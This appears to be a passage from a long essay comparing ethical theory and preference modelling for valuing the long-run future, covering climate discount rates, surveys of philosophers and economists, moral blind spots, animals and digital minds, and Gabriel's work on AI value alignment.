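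Prescriptivists also point out that people who haven't been born can't lend, borrow or save. Interest rates reflect how impatient people are to enjoy their own money, not how much harm to others is acceptable.

The main difficulty for Stern is that his figures seem to require enormous sacrifices. Weitzman considers a family that cares about its descendants as Stern's figures imply, and can earn a constant return *r* on its savings. The family should save a share (*r* − *δ*)/(*ηr*) of its income, which is 98% if the return is 5%. Nobody saves this much, and the sacrifice would benefit descendants who would be far richer anyway.

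Raising *η* to 2 halves the share to 49%, which avoids the most extreme result while still treating generations equally. Several philosophers also reply that future wellbeing can be just as valuable as ours even if we aren't obliged to do whatever produces the most value. Both replies seem reasonable, but the first requires a higher discount rate than Stern's.

In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) object that Stern ignored agent-relative ethics, on which people may care more about those close to them. They trace this view to David Hume and think most people in the world probably hold it. But this view doesn't support a constant rate of time preference. I may care more about my grandchildren than about strangers in 2300, but that gives me no reason to care more about strangers in 2300 than about strangers in 2400.

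### Should markets set it?

Nordhaus's approach is called descriptive. He chose values of *δ* and *η* that produce a discount rate matching the returns that investments actually earn. On this approach, the rates that philosophers consider ethically acceptable are irrelevant.

One argument for using the market interest rate appeals to democracy. If people were willing to wait for less than the market rate, they would lend more and the rate would fall. The rate therefore shows how much people want in return for waiting, and a democratic government should respect that. Weitzman accused Stern of behaving like a philosopher-king. He thought that economists should keep their own preferences apart from other people's, and that Stern should at least have tried to infer society's rate from how people behave.

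The other argument is about opportunity cost, which is what the money could have achieved elsewhere. Suppose a climate project costs $100 today and yields $1,000 of benefits in a century. If other investments return 6% a year, the $100 would grow to about $34,000 over the same century. Future people would apparently be much better off if the money were invested elsewhere.

Kelleher thinks this argument fails even if environmental benefits can be given a price. Following the philosopher John Broome, he points out that most private investment increases emissions, and that investors' returns leave out the harm those emissions cause. That harm would have to be subtracted before the return could serve as a benchmark. But most of it comes much later, so one already needs a discount rate to work out how much to subtract.

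Greaves shows that part of the conflict disappears once two questions are separated. The Ramsey rule tests whether a project is better than consuming the money now, while the return on other investments tests whether another project would be better still. If a climate project passes the first test but fails the second, society should be investing more than it does. But failing the second test is a reason to reject the climate project only if somebody will actually make the better investment and leave the proceeds to future people.

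Anyone who uses market behaviour also has to decide which market to use. Weitzman reports that short-term US Treasury bills returned about 1% a year after inflation, and shares about 7%. The $1 million of damage is worth about $370,000 today at 1%, which is more than on Stern's figures, and about $1,200 at 7%. The economist William Cline, who reached conclusions like Stern's in the early 1990s, defended his rate of 1.5% partly by citing Treasury bills.

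In theory, the right discount rate depends on whether preventing climate damage pays off most when the economy is doing well, as shares do. Economic models usually assume it does, because they treat damage as a percentage of total output. Weitzman thought this assumption was mostly a historical accident. Climate change mainly affects farming, coasts and natural landscapes, which may depend little on progress in computing or medicine. If the payoffs are only half tied to the economy, the rate for a century ahead is about 1.7%, which is close to Stern's.

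Baum (2009) argues in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates* that the descriptive approach imposes ethical views just as much as the prescriptive one. The descriptive approach counts only people alive now, measures their views through particular kinds of market behaviour, and combines them by "one dollar, one vote". Someone with $1 million to lend has a thousand times as much influence on the interest rate as someone with $1,000, a weighting that few people who defend market rates as democratic would accept in an election.

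Baum concludes that the two labels are deeply misleading. He is right that market rates aren't neutral. But choosing a method and accepting the result the data give is still different from choosing the value of *δ* directly. If Nordhaus found that returns had fallen, he would have to lower his rate, whereas no fact about people's behaviour would have changed Stern's view that generations count equally.

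### Five jobs for a discount rate

Kelleher thinks many of these disputes arise because people use "the" discount rate for different purposes. He distinguishes three descriptive approaches and two prescriptive ones.

| Approach | What the rate is meant to do |
|---|---|
| Opportunity-cost descriptivism | Show whether another investment would yield more |
| Goulder–Williams descriptivism | Show whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers |
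| Revealed-ranking descriptivism | Rank futures by the present generation's preferences |
| Prescriptivism about value | Rank futures by how good they are |
| Prescriptivism about all of ethics | Rank futures by how good they are and by rights and justice |

He rejects the first approach for Broome's reason. He names the second after the economists Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams, who suggested that Nordhaus was really taking this approach. Nordhaus imagined that people today cut emissions, borrow enough to make up for the cost, and leave the debt to later generations. If the cuts are worth more to those generations than the debt, everyone gains. Market rates are relevant because they determine how fast the debt grows.

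This would be a strong argument if governments really did borrow and repay in this way. But the test requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers, so a policy can pass even if the losers receive nothing. Economists have also shown that a change and its reversal can both pass, which means the test can give contradictory advice. Kelleher thinks these problems should have ended the method long ago. Yet in 2010 the US government cited the compensation test to explain why it relied mainly on market rates to estimate the harm from carbon emissions.

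Kelleher thinks the other three approaches can be compatible. Weitzman seems to want a ranking based on present people's preferences, and Stern seems to want one based on value. Kelleher reads the economist Partha Dasgupta as wanting a ranking that takes all of ethics into account. One person could be interested in all three rankings and use a different discount rate for each. Philosophers who criticise Weitzman for answering a moral question wrongly may therefore have misunderstood what he was asking.

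This clears up some of the confusion, but it doesn't tell a government what to do. A minister setting a carbon tax could read three correct reports, one for each task, that recommend three different taxes. Stern and Weitzman would probably still disagree about which report the minister should act on.

### What do the experts recommend?

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 200 experts about the risk-free discount rate. The median recommendation was 2%, and more than three quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. Individual recommendations ranged from 0% to 10% in an earlier version of the study (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2015), although over 90% of the experts accepted some rate between 1% and 3%.

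Those experts were mostly economists, who have no special training in what we owe to later generations, so Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had published on discounting. *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* compares the replies of 29 philosophers, out of 46 contacted, with those of 197 economists, out of 627 contacted.

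| | Philosophers | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recommended rate | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Median recommended rate | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Median *δ* | 0% | 0.5% |
| Median *η* | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Mean weight on ethical rather than market considerations | 78.5% | 61.5% |
| Comfortable with a rate of 2% | All but one | 77% |

The philosophers cared less about when people live and, if anything, slightly more about inequality. When the economy is growing, these differences push the discount rate in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. When Nesje and colleagues put each group's median views into an updated version of Nordhaus's own climate model, both led to about 1.4°C of warming by the end of the century and a cost of just over $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020.

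In their written comments, the economists and philosophers gave very different reasons. Economists mostly wanted to add things to the standard model, such as uncertainty about growth or the rising value of scarce natural places. Philosophers more often doubted that anyone should make such decisions by adding up wellbeing, and wrote about rights, duties and sustainability. One would set *η* at 1.5 for most purposes but at zero for wrongful harms such as climate change, so that the victims' wealth would not excuse harming them. Another appealed to the Confucian idea of differentiated love to defend a positive *δ* that falls to zero within a few generations.

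Only about a fifth of each group recommended the rate that their own values of *δ*, *η* and *g* imply. Many of the others were probably considering something the Ramsey rule leaves out, though some may just have picked a number that sounded reasonable.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Just 15 of the philosophers gave numbers, and some questions had only 10 answers. With so few answers, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. The philosophers who refused to give a number may also be the ones who object most to discounting. It also takes much less to be comfortable with 2% than to think it correct. Still, very few people in either group would accept a rate above 5%, so the survey counts against Nordhaus's figure as a guide to what experts now think.

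Governments haven't settled on a discount rate either. New York State raised its estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide from $40 to $125 when it switched from a 3% rate to 2%. In November 2023, the US federal government also adopted 2% as its standard rate, based largely on the returns on Treasury bonds. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a return to guidance from 2003, which uses 3% and 7% but allows agencies to test lower rates when a policy affects later generations. The present value of $1 million of damage in a century thus fell from $138,000 to $52,000 at 3% or $1,200 at 7%, although the ethical arguments and the public's patience can't have changed much in those 14 months.

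### From one century to many

The experts would no longer agree over a much longer horizon. Consumption per person can't grow by 2% a year for 10,000 years, since it would then be about 10⁸⁶ times as high as it is now. If growth stops, *ηg* is zero and only pure time preference is left, on which philosophers and economists differ most. In the climate model, the median philosopher's *δ* was 0.075% and the median economist's was 0.5%. Over 1,000 years without growth, the philosopher would give future wellbeing about 70 times as much weight as the economist.

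Weitzman suggested dealing with uncertainty about the discount rate by averaging the present values that different rates give, rather than the rates themselves. Someone who thinks Stern and Nordhaus are equally likely to be right would average their values for the damage, $249,000 and $4,700, to get about $127,000. That corresponds to a rate of 2.1%, much closer to Stern's rate than to Nordhaus's. The further ahead one looks, the closer the combined rate gets to the lowest rate one takes seriously.

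Averaging the two views may be sensible if the uncertainty is about facts, such as future growth. If it is about ethics, the average has the same problem with common units as other attempts to combine moral theories. Weitzman's method treats a dollar today as equally valuable on both views, but one could instead treat a dollar in 100 years that way. Stern would then trade one of today's dollars for about 4 future ones and Nordhaus for about 211, which averages to 108. On this basis, the $1 million of damage is worth only $9,300 today, and the combined rate is 4.8%.

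Markets also provide little evidence about the distant future. Few loans last longer than a few decades, and people mostly save for their own old age or for children they know. How someone trades off 2030 against 2050 is very little evidence of what they want for the year 5000, or of whether they want anything for it at all.

Figures that hardly matter for climate policy can also greatly change judgements about the far future. If Stern had put the yearly chance of extinction at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the value he put on the damage would have risen only from $249,000 to about $272,000. But at a constant yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and at 0.01% about 10,000. That change makes the estimated value of the whole future roughly ten times larger, even before counting population growth.

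The discount rate is also a tool for evaluating small changes to a future whose broad shape is already fixed. It measures how much an extra dollar is worth to people who will exist anyway and have a given income. Extinction and the settlement of other galaxies aren't small changes, so judging them requires a value function for the whole future. Greaves notes that the standard framework takes the size of the population as given. Applying its formula to populations of different sizes would mean adopting the total view, and no one could determine from interest rates whether that view is right.

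## What does each approach overlook?

Someone can apply either approach to the whole long-run future correctly and still leave out something important. A theorist may rank futures by a formula that few people care about, or that omits a value nobody has thought to include. Someone modelling preferences may approve of a future because its inhabitants like it, and miss a grave wrong that they accept. Economists who disagree about the discount rate have an easier task, because they mostly agree that they are weighing costs now against damage later.

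### Futures that nobody would be moved to create

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if some moral view is correct whatever anyone thinks of it, most people would probably find it weird or even alien. They might learn which future is best and not care, much as people can believe they ought to give to charity and still not give. Or, if believing that something is right always motivates people a little, they might avoid finding out what is right. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, you might conclude after countless years of reflection that your partner's interests matter no more than anyone else's, and that the money for their birthday present should go elsewhere, but most people would probably buy the present anyway.

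Some philosophers think a theory is wrong if it counts things as good for people who are unmoved by them. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if it might fail to engage them. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, illustrates the appeal of this idea with Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to say that all three are good for her anyway. But Fanciullo rejects the stricter rule that nothing is good for people unless they value it. Babies, cats and dogs probably can't value anything in the required sense, yet health is good for them. He thinks it is enough for the person to have some positive feeling in connection with the thing.

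This weaker condition rules out few futures. Beings who live in constant bliss would meet it because they have plenty of positive feeling, even if nobody alive today wants to create them. The condition also covers only what is good for a person, and a world might be better in ways that benefit nobody in it. *The Reified Referent* argues against that possibility, which MacAskill's Saturation View relies on. It objects that possibly nobody ever experiences the pattern of variety that the view values, so counting the pattern amounts to inventing someone who does. This should convince people who think only experiences matter, but many people who refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine seem to think other things matter too.

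A ranking of futures can be correct even if it motivates nobody. Slave-owners' indifference to the arguments for abolition was no reason to doubt those arguments. But the lack of motivation is a more serious objection if value depends on what people would want after reflection, because a future that nobody would want even on reflection couldn't then be the best one.

### Values that nobody has put into a formula

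Theorists can compare only the theories they have. In his April 2026 draft for Forethought, MacAskill says he knows of no earlier formal theory of population ethics on which variety itself makes a world better. Yet Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz all suggested versions of the idea that a perfectly good God would create many kinds of worthwhile life instead of only the best kind. If MacAskill is right, anyone who compared the formal theories before 2026 gave no weight to variety itself, which philosophers had discussed for over two thousand years.

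Calculations can hide this kind of gap. Suppose someone has 40% credence in a linear view, 30% in a bounded view, and 30% in both leaving out something important. They can only calculate with the two views they can write down, so they scale those credences up to 57% and 43%. The calculation then excludes their remaining doubt, which might have changed the answer.

Many of the world's most popular moral views are also hard to write as value functions. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several on which the world is already in a catastrophe. For many religious believers, the catastrophe is that most people follow the wrong faith or none. For environmentalists, it is the destruction of species and ecosystems, and for opponents of abortion, it is over 70 million abortions a year. But in their mathematical analysis, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only rankings that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's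 conditions. The view that no amount of happiness could make up for any loss of worship violates the continuity condition, so the analysis excludes it.

Theorists can fairly reply that the solution is more theorising, since MacAskill did eventually write down a theory that values variety. But this helps only after somebody has noticed what is missing. Surveys can reveal a problem earlier, because people can dislike a future without being able to say why.

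### Whose intuitions?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes a more political complaint. It criticises the study of existential risks, which are usually defined as threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential. Cremer and Kemp argue that the dominant approach combines utilitarianism, longtermism and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits. Most people don't share these values, yet researchers in the field often speak for humanity as a whole. They add that the approach suits the interests of elites who are themselves increasing the risks.

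The field is probably unusual. In surveys on extinction, people committed to reducing existential risk gave very different answers from the general public. This matters because theorists have to decide which unattractive implications to accept, and other people might choose differently.

Theorists would have a stronger case if they could show that their training improves their judgement, but *Notes on the Possibility of Moral Progress* points out that we have no theory of what makes a moral argument good. We know something about which arguments people find convincing, but not whether people are right to be convinced. In his response to comments on the Saturation View, MacAskill tells readers who prefer a world of identical blissful lives that this is "totally fair", and that his view probably won't move them much. He then offers them further arguments that also rely on intuitions.

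An unrepresentative group can still be right. The first people to campaign against slavery were a small and odd minority, and few people share physicists' opinions about quantum mechanics. But moral theorists, unlike physicists, can't test their opinions by experiment, so Cremer and Kemp's complaint is a good reason for them to be less confident and to check their intuitions against other people's. It doesn't show that any particular theory is false.

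### What people learn by living differently

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* (2026), a critique of the Saturation View, agrees with MacAskill that varied lives are better than endless copies of one excellent life, but argues that he misunderstands why. It claims that variety matters because people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways.

The idea comes from Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill. Humboldt thought that people need both freedom and varied situations to develop their abilities. Mill argued that nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit each person, so society should permit "experiments in living" and learn from the results. Artisans, traders and families know things about their own circumstances that nobody else does, and they can't write all of it down. Markets, common law and science let people benefit from each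 other's knowledge without anyone collecting it. MacAskill, by contrast, imagines a fixed map of every possible kind of experience.

Cosmos Institute also cites Karl Popper, who argued that if human knowledge grows, we can't predict now what people will discover later. Anyone who ranks possible futures therefore has to make assumptions about what people will learn and come to value. People normally settle such questions by making their case, hearing objections and sometimes giving up. Cosmos Institute complains that MacAskill replaces this process with the settled intuitions of one philosopher and a few collaborators.

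But Popper was arguing against predictions of history, whereas a value function only specifies how good a future would be if it came about. Nobody in 1400 could have foreseen jazz, but a theory that valued happiness could still have ranked a future with jazz by how happy people were. Popper's argument is more of a problem if people discover a new kind of good that the theory doesn't cover even in general terms. It is at least as serious a problem for forecasts based on preferences, which require predicting what people will want.

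Cosmos Institute accepts that some futures are much better than others. Its critique opens by comparing two imagined futures and appealing to what most people would prefer, much as MacAskill does. A government that refuses to adopt any theory still has to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction. That decision implies some ranking of futures, which people can't check unless someone states it.

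A reader asked whether Cosmos Institute was against all theorising. Cosmos Institute replied that it objected to encoding preferences in a formula and presenting the output as though it had been derived. It also credited MacAskill with being open about putting moral judgements into scientific form. This objection is much weaker than the original claim that theorising about populations from the top down will always lead to problems.

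Experiments in living can't answer every question. For example, no one would be left to learn from extinction. The people who take part in an experiment also learn most of what it reveals, and they may miss its effects on others. Farmers who tried keeping hens in cages learned more about the price of eggs than about how the cages affected the hens. And freedom may not produce variety. MacAskill suggests that future beings might each seek the best life for themselves and all choose the same one, even though they would have preferred a more varied world. Still, Mill's argument gives theorists a good reason to value futures in which people can go on experimenting. Another reader suggested working out the best process for discovering values, rather than trying to work out which future is best.

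### Contented societies that do wrong

The most serious objection to preference modelling is that most people can approve of something terrible. The Romans prided themselves on being more civilised than the "barbarians" because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. If someone had surveyed Roman citizens about the ideal future, most would probably have described a rich and peaceful empire that still had slaves.

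The philosopher Evan Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves many members of society. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), he argues that we are probably committing one now without knowing it. Almost every society in history has had horrifying blind spots, and hundreds of generations wrongly thought they had the right values. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to be correct, especially as our parents' generation wasn't.

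His second argument is that we could go wrong in very many ways. We could be mistaken about who matters, what harms them, how to punish crime, how much to help the poor, or what we owe to later generations. Suppose we are 95% sure that each of 15 practices is not catastrophically wrong, and that these judgements are independent. The chance that none of them is catastrophically wrong is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so at least one probably is.

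The result depends heavily on the assumption that the 15 possible mistakes are independent. If they excluded one another, as punishing criminals too harshly excludes punishing them too leniently, the chance of having made one would rise from 54% to 75%. But if the same kind of good judgement protected us from all of them, so that we were either right about all or wrong about all, the chance would be only 5%. The 95% is also invented. Williams thinks the true list is much longer and that some mistakes on it are much more likely than 5%, and he may well be right, but the calculation can't show that.

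Slavery can be condemned without modern values, because the slaves themselves wanted to be free. So one could also object to his first argument, which is that people will always find fault with the past if they judge it by present values, even if values merely drift.

The best reply on behalf of preference modelling is that the failure was largely in whose preferences counted, which a survey that gave everyone an equal say would have revealed. In 1860, slaves made up about 57% of the population of South Carolina. A vote of all adults there would probably have ended slavery, but only white men could vote. This reply doesn't completely solve the problem. Slaves were only about 13% of the whole US population, so they would have been a minority in a national vote. People can also hate being slaves without objecting to slavery. In ancient Rome, for example, freed slaves often bought slaves of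 their own.

Critics of slavery also appealed to values that other people already held. In 1688, Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested that slave-owners were breaking the rule of treating others as they would want to be treated. In 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued that Americans were violating the principles of their own Declaration of Independence. A good model of idealised preferences might therefore have detected the mistake. But somebody had to construct the argument first, and doing so is a kind of moral theorising.

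Moral theorists have a mixed record too. Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature. In a passage Karnofsky quotes in *Future-proof ethics*, the philosopher Peter Singer says Plato thought that Greeks should enslave only non-Greeks in war.

Modelling preferences also doesn't require preserving present opinions forever. *Don't Leave Your Fingerprints on the Future* argues that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals, and would prefer to leave room for moral growth. If so, a model that includes this preference would count against making today's values permanent. But people may want room for growth in general and still refuse to change a particular practice that benefits them.

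### Beings with no say

Oppressed groups brought about much of the moral progress of the last few centuries by persuading, protesting and going on strike. As Forethought notes, chickens can't do any of these things, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year.

Preferences are of some use for animals, because behaviour can reveal what they want. For example, researchers have measured how hard hens will push against a weighted door to reach a nest. But someone modelling preferences still has to decide how much a hen's wants count compared with a person's, and the hen can't take part in that decision.

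Giving animals even a very low weight can have large effects. Williams supposes that pigs are a hundredth as conscious as humans, and that the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. Killing the 100 million pigs that Americans slaughter each year would then be as bad as killing a million people. Biologists often estimate that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive. If each counted a millionth as much as a person, together they would count over a thousand times as much as humanity.

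Theorists find conclusions like this hard to accept. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. It finds that all three endorse general principles that could put human interests far below those of animals or near-future AI, but play this down and suggest fairly conservative measures. Comparing theories at least draws attention to animals' interests. But if theorists moderate their conclusions to fit common sense, they may bring back the prejudices they were trying to correct.

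Digital minds could be easier to overlook than animals, since a designer could make them never complain. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work, and if they have moral standing, switching them off might count as killing them. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people who profit from digital minds could persuade themselves that such minds are mere tools, perhaps with help from AI advisers biased toward that view by their training. Giving digital minds full rights might also be risky, because they could soon outnumber human voters. A survey of humans would reflect human interests in this dispute, and one that included digital minds would partly reflect their designers' choices.

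On other questions, most people have no view to measure. For example, Williams discusses some evidence that the two halves of a human brain might each be conscious. In the worst case, one half gives orders and the other is a frustrated servant, which would mean about 300 million slaves in the United States alone. Hardly anyone has an opinion about this, but people tend to answer survey questions they have never considered, so a researcher could easily mistake their guesses for preferences.

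Someone modelling preferences could instead ask how people want society to investigate such questions, and whom they would trust to do it. Many people who have no opinion about consciousness might still want scientists to find out whether digital workers would be conscious before anyone builds a billion of them. Their answers would give some guidance about what to do next, but wouldn't rank the futures.

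### Agreement that may not last

Surveys can make people's values look more similar than they are. Nearly everyone wants to be healthy and reasonably rich, whatever else they want. Forethought suggests that this agreement could break down once health and wealth are plentiful, because they are mostly means to other ends.

The three main theories of wellbeing show how this could happen. On the first, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. The second adds other goods, such as knowledge and friendship. On the third, people are better off when they get what they want. Today, all three support giving a sick child medicine. But someone who could design any life might choose undisturbed bliss on the first theory, a life of learning and close friendships on the second, and something different on the third.

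Suppose Hana, Omar and Priya each hold a different one of these theories, and that curing disease and ending poverty would take 40 units of resources. All three would do this first, then spend the rest on their own idea of a good life. If they have 20 units today, they agree on how to spend all of them, so a survey of their present priorities would find no disagreement. If they later have 100 units, they will agree on how to spend 40% of them, and if they have a million, only 0.004%.

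People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more. Two people who start from the same spot can end up at most 20 metres apart if they each walk 10 metres, but they could end up 200 miles apart if they each walk 100 miles. People's views might diverge even further if they could redesign their own minds or rely on different AI advisers.

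Some agreement may also come from social pressure. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If agreement on other issues depends on similar pressure, it might not survive among communities in distant star systems.

Preference modellers can reply by asking people about rich futures directly, as the researchers who surveyed people about their ideal lives did. They can also point out that better evidence may resolve some present disagreements, such as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Theorists face the same danger if they test their theories only on present policies, where the theories mostly agree. Applying each theory to extreme futures makes the differences easier to notice,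 but it doesn't show which theory is right.

### Can a theory guard against moral error?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that common sense has a horrible track record in ethics. People once considered it a father's duty to beat his wife and children, and lynch mobs burned people at picnics. Karnofsky therefore looks for "future-proof" ethics, which would lead to decisions that still look good after a great deal of moral progress. His proposal has three parts:

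- **Systemisation:** derive moral judgements from a few well-examined principles instead of judging each case by intuition.
- **Thin utilitarianism:** use consistent weights to compare benefits and harms to different beings.
- **Sentientism:** count every being that can feel pleasure or suffering, including animals and possibly AI systems.

The first part is meant to reduce the influence of prejudice and self-interest. It is easier to examine a few principles carefully than thousands of separate reactions, and science also predicts unfamiliar cases better by using simple general laws. The third part covers the beings that surveys leave out. Karnofsky also mentions Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian who died in 1832. Bentham supported equal rights for women, wanted to abolish slavery and decriminalise homosexual acts, and was an early advocate of animal rights.

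Bentham's record is impressive but may not be typical. The utilitarians who are famous today may be famous partly because their causes won. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and utilitarian, attacked Mill's arguments for liberty and women's equality. Karnofsky accepts that the track record is only suggestive, since utilitarians could have been ahead of their time for reasons unrelated to utilitarianism.

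Being systematic isn't enough to make an ethical theory good either. Someone can derive strict rules from a religious doctrine and apply them consistently, however cruel the results. Weighing harms consistently can also lead to conclusions that many people would consider new moral errors. If a death is a billion times as bad as getting a speck of dust in the eye, then it is better to spare two billion people the speck than to save a life. Karnofsky, who doesn't fully endorse his own system, compromises between it and common sense. He also keeps personal rules against deceiving people and breaking promises.

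Many of Karnofsky's readers objected that future people will have different values, but not necessarily better ones. They argued that we think morality has improved because we judge the past by our own standards, and that people from the past would probably think it had declined. Karnofsky replies in *"Moral Progress" vs. the Simple Passage of Time* that by progress he means only changes his readers would consider improvements, for instance because they came from better knowledge or reasoning. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would believe after learning and reflecting more, just as someone can think taste in art is subjective and still want to develop better taste.

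In the LessWrong discussion of *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, a commenter worried that what sounds and feels good might be a reasonable guide to what is right at first, but become a worse one as society tries harder and harder to achieve it. Karnofsky answered that he doesn't plan to defer to his future self. He asks what that person would think after doing the kinds of things he now expects to improve his views. This answers the charge that he simply defers to whoever comes later, but it doesn't show that reflection leads to better values. He still has to decide which things would improve his views, and his present values may influence the choice.

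Future-proof ethics is probably most useful against the common mistake of leaving out beings who can suffer. It is less useful against mistakes in how someone weighs different goods or in the principles themselves.

### How could anyone find the blind spots?

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) mentions another kind of safeguard. It cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who argued in 2002 that some institutions and social practices can make a whole society less likely to go morally wrong. Williams gives an example of why institutions matter. Suppose a philosopher knows that we should protect conscious beings, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make nets that don't harm them. This knowledge doesn't make dolphins safer until the three talk to each other and their conclusion reaches the people who fish or make the laws.

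Different blind spots call for different evidence:

| Approach | Blind spot | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory comparison | A future that nobody would be moved to create | Asking people whether they want it after they have heard the arguments |
| Theory comparison | A value that no formal theory includes | Cases in which people reject what every theory implies |
| Theory comparison | Intuitions peculiar to theorists | Putting the same cases to people with very different backgrounds |
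| Theory comparison | Goods that people discover by living differently | Accounts from people who have tried more than one way of life |
| Preference modelling | A wrong that most people accept | Testimony from its victims, and conflicts with principles people already hold |
| Preference modelling | Beings with no say | Research on sentience and behaviour, with arguments about how much each being counts |
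| Preference modelling | Questions on which people have no view | Long, informed discussion, followed by checks on whether the new opinions last |
| Preference modelling | Agreement on means but not on ends | Asking about futures in which everyone is already healthy and rich |

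## Which should come first, and can they be combined?

A large random sample of the public might hear the arguments, discuss them for a month and still prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of the best feasible future, even though the most plausible ethical theory ranks the gamble higher. Theorists and preference modellers would then both have reason to look for mistakes in their own work. If they found none, they would still have to decide which verdict to follow.

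### Why theory might come first

The argument for starting with ethical theory has four premises:

1. People can want things that are bad for themselves or for others.
2. Anyone who judges futures by preferences therefore has to choose which preferences to count, and how heavily.
3. Making that choice requires a norm, meaning a standard for what ought to count.
4. Facts about what people want can't supply the norm.

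If all four are true, some ethical claim has to come before any use of preferences. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, defends versions of all four in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The paper is about which values AI systems should follow, but its argument applies more widely. Some people are addicted to things that harm them, some want to control other people's private lives, and some want to see others fail. Better information wouldn't always help, since, as David Hume held, someone who knows all the facts and reasons perfectly can still want to hurt people.

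A definition of "rational" that rules out worthless aims, such as counting blades of grass at the expense of one's health and friendships, already includes a view about what is worth wanting.

The first three premises are hard to deny. A subjectivist would reject the fourth, but even if it is true, the argument shows only that some ethics has to come first, not that a complete value function should overrule what people want. The norm "Count every living adult equally, and ignore wishes to hurt others" is enough to start a survey, but it doesn't settle whether value has a ceiling or whether a larger population is better.

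Estlund (2020) argues in *Precis of Utopophobia*, a summary of his book on standards of social justice, that demanding theories aren't refuted by the common complaint that people are too selfish to live up to them. People may be able to do something even if they never will. For example, he says he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he never will.

Perhaps some people can't even bring themselves to try. Estlund imagines Bill, who is so selfish that he can't bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish. Nobody would excuse Bill on those grounds. Estlund then adds Nina, Kim and eventually the whole of humanity. Each person's case is the same as Bill's, so they aren't excused either, however many of them there are.

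Estlund is writing about what justice requires, but his point seems at least as strong for rankings of futures, because calling a future better doesn't require anyone to do anything. He also explains why forecasts of bad behaviour still matter. In one example, Professor Procrastinate ought to agree to write a book review and then write it, but if he is never going to write it, he probably shouldn't agree.

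The same problem comes up with institutions. Suppose a world government would be worth 100 if later generations ran it honestly and −50 if they didn't, while having none would be worth 0. Founding one would then have a higher expected value than having none only if the chance of honest rule were above one in three. Ethical theory can supply the three values, but the probability depends on what future officials will want, so even someone who puts theory first needs a model of preferences before deciding what to do.

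### Why preferences might come first

One argument for starting with preferences is that ethical theories may have nothing else to be right about. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a view of this kind. On this view, if the question "what is right?" means anything, it means what our present way of making decisions would lead to if we knew more and made other such improvements to it. Ethical theories are then guesses about the result.

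People who put idealised preferences first would still spend much of their time comparing theories, because no survey can measure those preferences directly. They would also have to say whose preferences count. If people's idealised preferences differ, there is a ranking of futures for each person but not one for humanity as a whole.

Another argument is that nobody is entitled to impose a contested theory on everyone else. Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people can hold very different beliefs about value, which the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Even someone who had discovered the moral truth probably couldn't persuade everyone by evidence and argument alone. Building a powerful technology around that truth would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it. Gabriel concludes that we should look for principles that people can accept as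 fair despite their disagreements.

Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. The first is that people might already agree on some of them for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they think such rights promote welfare. But the most widely accepted rights only forbid things, and rights to goods such as health care have less support. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the same five principles, including fairness and privacy, came up repeatedly but that the writers meant very different things by them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa or South and Central America.

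People could instead ask what they would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want to keep some control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off people most. However, the veil can't settle population ethics for the long-run future, because someone must first decide who is behind it. People who know they will exist have reason to choose the highest average wellbeing, however small the population, while people who might never exist have reason to choose a larger population to improve their chances of existing.

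Gabriel's third option is to add up people's views or have them vote, which again raises the problems of Arrow's theorem and who gets a vote.

This is a good argument against letting a few theorists decide for everyone, but it concerns who may decide, and a fair procedure could still choose a bad future. It also rests on the ethical claim that people are free and equal. And Gabriel would use fair principles to limit what anyone's preferences can justify, rather than have AI systems simply satisfy preferences.

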